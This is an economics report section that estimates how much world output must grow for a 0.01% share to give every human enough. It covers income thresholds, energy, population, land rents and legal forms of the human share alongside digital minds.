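If N humans each need an amount T to have enough, they need N × T altogether. Dividing by total output Y gives the share they need:

s = N × T(Y) / Y

The threshold is written T(Y) because it may depend on total output. The formula assumes that humans divide their share equally, and any inequality among them would raise the share they need. The results below are this report's own calculations, based on inputs from other people's work.

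### What 0.01% would pay today

The UN population division's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected in April that world output in 2026 would be $126.3 trillion, and Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports an update to $128 trillion in October. At the newer figure, 0.01% of output is $12.8 billion, or $1.56 per person per year.

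A threshold of $50,000 a year per person would give a household of two $100,000, the income above which more money did little to relieve the unhappiest Americans. Providing this for everyone would take $410 trillion a year, or 3.2 times what the world now produces. For 0.01% of output to be enough, output would have to grow about 32,000-fold, which is 15 doublings. That would take about 400 years at 2.6% a year, the IMF's projected growth rate for 2026 at market exchange rates, or 40 years at 30% a year.

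Market exchange rates understate what people in poorer countries can buy. Adjusted for purchasing power, the IMF figure for 2026 is $222.8 trillion, and 0.01% of it is $2.72 per person. The growth needed for that share to reach $50,000 per person falls to 18,000-fold, which is less than one doubling below the requirement at market rates. For the rough decent-living figure of $7,000, the growth needed falls to about 2,600-fold.

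So the split can't safely begin at today's level of wealth. If the threshold stays at $50,000, humans need 32% of output when the world is ten times as rich as now and 3.2% when it is a hundred times as rich. The share they need falls to 0.01% only after all 15 doublings.

### When the threshold rises with total output

Historical records suggest that the elasticity of the threshold is between 0.6 and 1 when people set the standard by their own judgment. If the elasticity with respect to *total* output is 0.5, each doubling of output raises the threshold by about 41%, so it takes two doublings to halve the required share. At 0.8 it takes five. The 15 doublings become 15/(1 − elasticity), which is 30 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 75 at 0.8. At an elasticity of 1, the required share never falls, however much output grows.

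The table shows how much output must grow from $50,000 for each of three possible human shares to meet the threshold. The smallest and largest shares come from Bostrom and Shulman's minimal levels, treated here as shares of output.

| Human share | Per person today | Threshold fixed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth each | $0.13 | 390,000-fold | 150 billion-fold | 9 × 10²⁷-fold |
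| 0.01% in total | $1.56 | 32,000-fold | 1 billion-fold | 3 × 10²²-fold |
| 10% in total | $1,561 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 34 million-fold |

One quadrillionth of all resources for each person alive adds up to 0.0008%, about a twelfth of the split's 0.01%. The 10% level is about 12,000 times as large as that 0.0008%. If the threshold is fixed, total resources would have to double between 13 and 14 times for the share needed to fall from 10% to 0.0008%, which is a long wait at present growth rates but doesn't matter much in the very long run. If the threshold rises with total resources at an elasticity of 0.8, the same fall would take 68 doublings.

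The larger numbers in the table seem less plausible as forecasts given the thresholds they imply. At an elasticity of 0.5, a person would need $1.6 billion a year to have enough after a billion-fold growth in output. At 0.8, a person would need about 5 × 10²² dollars a year by the time a 0.01% share was enough. In surveys, most people who described their ideal life wanted a one-time prize of $10 million or less. Human wants alone seem very unlikely to push the threshold so high, but rising costs might, for instance if humans had to hire ever faster assistants or pay ever higher rents.

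### When only human incomes set the standard

Far less growth is needed if people judge what is enough by comparing themselves with other humans. Suppose the threshold is again $50,000 at today's average human income of $15,600, and rises only with human income. Growth that goes to digital minds then does not raise the threshold, so humans can catch up with it.

At an elasticity of 0.5, human income catches up with the threshold at about $160,000 a year, having grown tenfold while the threshold grew only 3.2-fold. A 0.01% share provides that income after output has grown about 100,000-fold, instead of a billion-fold. At an elasticity of 0.8, income catches up at $5.3 million a year, after output has grown 3.4 million-fold instead of 3 × 10²²-fold.

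With an elasticity of 1, the threshold stays at 3.2 times the average human income, so even 100% of resources wouldn't give everyone enough. If people instead set the threshold at half the average human income (many official poverty lines are half the median), everyone would meet it at any level of income, even $1.56 a year, provided humans shared equally. A standard that depends only on human incomes therefore also needs an absolute minimum.

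### The same sums in energy

Money is a poor measure for a world with very different prices, so it helps to repeat the calculation in energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts total supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, a continuous flow of about 19 terawatts. A 0.01% share of that is 0.23 watts per person, which would barely run a night light. Decent living takes about 485 watts of final energy per person, some 2,000 times as much. It takes even more in primary supply, because power stations and refineries lose some of the energy.

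The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A ten-thousandth of that, shared among 8.2 billion people, is 4.7 terawatts each, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses now. A quadrillionth of the Sun's output is 380 gigawatts in total, about 13 million times what one person in the richest households in the income surveys might use.

The sunlight that reaches the Earth falls between these extremes. It carries roughly 174,000 terawatts, and 0.01% of that is 2,100 watts per person, which is four times the decent-living figure but only about a quarter of total energy supply per person in the United States. This also assumes that somebody captures all of the sunlight, which would leave the planet dark. The split can therefore be very generous to humans only if most of the resources are in space.

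Energy use also gives a rough idea of which growth figures are physically possible. At today's ratio of energy to output, an economy 32,000 times as large would use 3.5 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The billion-fold growth needed at an elasticity of 0.5 would take about 1/20,000 of the Sun's output, and the growth needed at 0.8 would take the output of 1.7 billion Suns. Output might grow much faster than energy use, since a better film needn't take more electricity than a worse one. But for growth to make a 0.01% share enough at an elasticity of 0.8, the economy would need either the energy of a galaxy or an enormous gain in efficiency.

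### More humans

UN DESA projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. That raises the growth needed for a fixed $50,000 per person from 32,000-fold to 40,000-fold, an increase of only a third of a doubling.

The projection doesn't account for an end to ageing. If the human population grew by 1% a year for a thousand years, it would be 21,000 times as large, and output would have to be 670 million times today's for 0.01% of it to provide the same threshold. In general, the required share rises whenever the population grows faster than output growth multiplied by (1 − elasticity). With output growing by 10% a year and an elasticity of 0.8, population growth of 2% a year is enough to stop the share from falling.

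*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes how, for most of history, populations grew until the marginal person had just enough to subsist. Land was the bottleneck, so the people who controlled it had the power. Bostrom and Shulman warn that with digital minds, a universal safety net needs limits on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run. A human who uploads and makes copies would raise the same problem for the human share.

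If each person gets a fixed share, each newborn's quadrillionth comes out of everybody else's resources rather than other humans' portions, and the human total reaches 0.01% at a population of 100 billion. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, for instance by having their wishes carried out. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever been born, so a quadrillionth for each of them would slightly exceed the whole human share under the split.

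### Land and scarcity rents

The share humans would need also depends on the prices of what they need. Automation may make food, clothes and medicine almost free while land and other things in fixed supply become more expensive. Suppose someone's $50,000 threshold consists of $40,000 for goods that machines can make and $10,000 for housing. If the goods fall to a hundredth of their current price and rents rise a thousandfold, that person needs $10,000,400, nearly all of it for rent.

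Whether rents rise is less obvious than it seems. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume or turn into the automated good. When everyone gives the same relative weight to land and the basic resource, total rent is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the stock of the basic resource, qX is what people spend on the automated good, and β/γ is how much they value land relative to the basic resource. Take M as 100 and β/γ as 1. If automated goods absorb 60, land earns 40. If they become so cheap that people spend only 20 on them, land earns 80. But if people respond to low prices by buying so much more that spending rises to 80, land earns just 20. Rents rise only if automation *lowers total spending* on automated goods.

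That depends on whether people run out of new things to want from machines. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting the effects of automation. The Mongolian might expect that once people could get all the yogurt, yurts and horse-like transport they wanted, they would spend everything else on singers. But people invented other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Digital minds could be even harder to satiate, since a mind that runs faster on more hardware always has a use for more. In Song's model, that would hold rents down.

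However, the fixed good in the model is something people enjoy directly, whereas land that digital minds use for data centres and solar farms is an input to the automated sector itself. Insatiable demand for computing could therefore push land prices up. The model's results are proofs and simulations under simple assumptions, not measurements of any real land market, which is an important gap when applying them to humans sharing a planet with digital minds.

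If humans need a fifth of the Earth's land, and land rents stay at 5% of world output, then humans need 1% of output for rent alone, however rich the world becomes. That is a hundred times the 0.01% they would receive under the split. As output grows, the elasticity of their threshold with respect to output approaches 1, even though their tastes and land use haven't changed. For 0.01% to cover the rent, land rents would have to fall to 0.05% of output or less.

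Humans avoid this if they own the land, because rising rents then cost them nothing. In Song's model, a group's share of the land's services is a weighted average of its share of the land and its share of other purchasing power. With equal weights, humans who have 0.01% of both get 0.01% of the services. If they own 1% of the land but still have 0.01% of other purchasing power, they get about 0.5%. They choose to rent out the rest of their land to richer bidders.

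Human company is also scarce, but the money spent on it goes to other humans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the relative price of status goods, proven origin and human connection will rise as machines make everything else cheap. In an experiment that the economist Alex Imas described in the same interview, people paid much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI, but the human print lost much of its extra value when there were 500 copies. A good life that includes a human nurse or teacher may therefore become more expensive, which would raise what some humans need from others but not what humanity needs from digital minds.

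### A share of what?

"Resources" could mean income, newly created wealth or natural resources, and 0.01% of each is a very different thing.

Suppose output grows a thousandfold. If humans get 0.01% of all income, each receives $1,561 a year, a tenth of the present average. If they keep their present income and also get 0.01% of the new income, each receives about $17,200. Giving humans a share of new wealth on top of what they already have can never leave them poorer as a group, so it is much safer in the early stages. After enough growth, the difference between the two arrangements hardly matters, because almost all wealth is new.

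How good a 0.01% share of natural resources would be for humans depends on which resources are counted. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and 0.01% of that is an area the size of Northern Ireland. Each person would have 1.8 square metres, far less than the 15 square metres of living space that the decent-living standard assumes. If the total is the mass of the solar system, the entire Earth is only about 0.0003% of it, so humans could keep their planet and still be owed more. But nearly all of that mass is in the Sun, where it is hard to use. The Earth is about 0.2% of the mass outside the Sun, which is twenty times humans' 0.01%. The Earth's share of the total market value could be anything, since beings who want to live there might bid up its price.

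Humans couldn't make up for a small share by working. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of income converges to zero, and wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to replace the worker. If $100 of computing could do a year of someone's job, that person's annual wage would be about $100. Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could become too low to live on. Total output can then rise while human wages fall, so a floor funded by taxes on those wages would fail when humans needed it most.

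In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect capital such as computers and robots to earn nearly all income eventually, and conclude that lasting redistribution has to come from owning it. They favour giving everyone a stake in that capital, or a basic income that is funded by taxing capital income and rises with it. In their model, it makes no difference to a country's population whether the gains it doesn't receive go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

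Song's simulations are a reason not to put the whole human share into computing hardware. When technology let a fixed stock of computers do more work, the rent on those computers fell almost to zero. The rent lasted only when the hardware set a hard limit on how much the economy could produce. A mixture of land, energy and broad claims on capital is probably safer than a large holding of any one of them.

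### Percentages, fixed amounts and indexed floors

The table compares three ways of writing the human share into a law or treaty: a permanent 0.01% of output, a fixed $50,000 per person, and a floor that starts at $50,000 and rises by half a percent for each 1% rise in total output.

| World output | What 0.01% pays each person | Share needed for the fixed amount | Share needed for the indexed floor |
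|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $1.56 | 320% | 320% |
| 100 times today's | $156 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 10,000 times | $15,600 | 0.03% | 3.2% |
| 1 million times | $1.56 million | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| 1 billion times | $1.56 billion | 0.0000003% | 0.01% |

A fixed amount protects humans best while output is still modest or might fall, provided the things they need don't become more expensive. If output halves, a percentage of it halves too, but a fixed amount stays the same as long as the economy can afford it. However, a fixed amount leaves humans with a share that shrinks towards zero as output grows, and with no claim to anything new, such as a treatment for ageing.

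A fixed percentage is better once the world is rich enough for it to exceed the threshold, because humans then gain from all further growth and nobody has to measure their needs. It is also the only one of the three that stays adequate if the threshold rises in step with total output, provided the percentage is large enough from the start. If the threshold starts at $7,000 per person in purchasing power, humans would permanently need about 26% of output, so even the 10% level would fall short.

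An indexed floor suits the middle cases, where nobody knows how rents, medical costs or the cost of taking part in society will change. The index should follow the price of what humans need, including housing and land. A general price index would mostly track what digital minds buy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, such an index might fall by 99% and cut the human payment from $50,000 to $500, even if human rents had risen. Indexing the floor to total output, as in the table, protects humans from being left behind, but it can require hundreds of times the share that the split gives them, for a very long time.

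Some needs are better met with goods than with cash. Song shows that cash leaves people at least as well off, by their own judgment, as goods they can't resell, if both take the same resources and there are no side effects. But providing a minimum in kind takes the fewest resources if the aim is to make sure that everyone actually has it. A rent allowance, unlike a right to a home, loses value when digital minds outbid humans for land.

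The arrangement with the fewest gaps would give humans a fixed percentage of output or a floor indexed to the cost of human needs, whichever is larger. If the threshold stays at $50,000, the floor would apply until output had grown 32,000-fold, and the percentage would apply after that. The difficulty comes early. At ten times today's output, the floor would take 32% of the total, and the rest might not be enough for digital minds if many already existed. Humans could avoid that conflict by waiting until the world was much richer to create most of them, but that growth may depend on digital minds.
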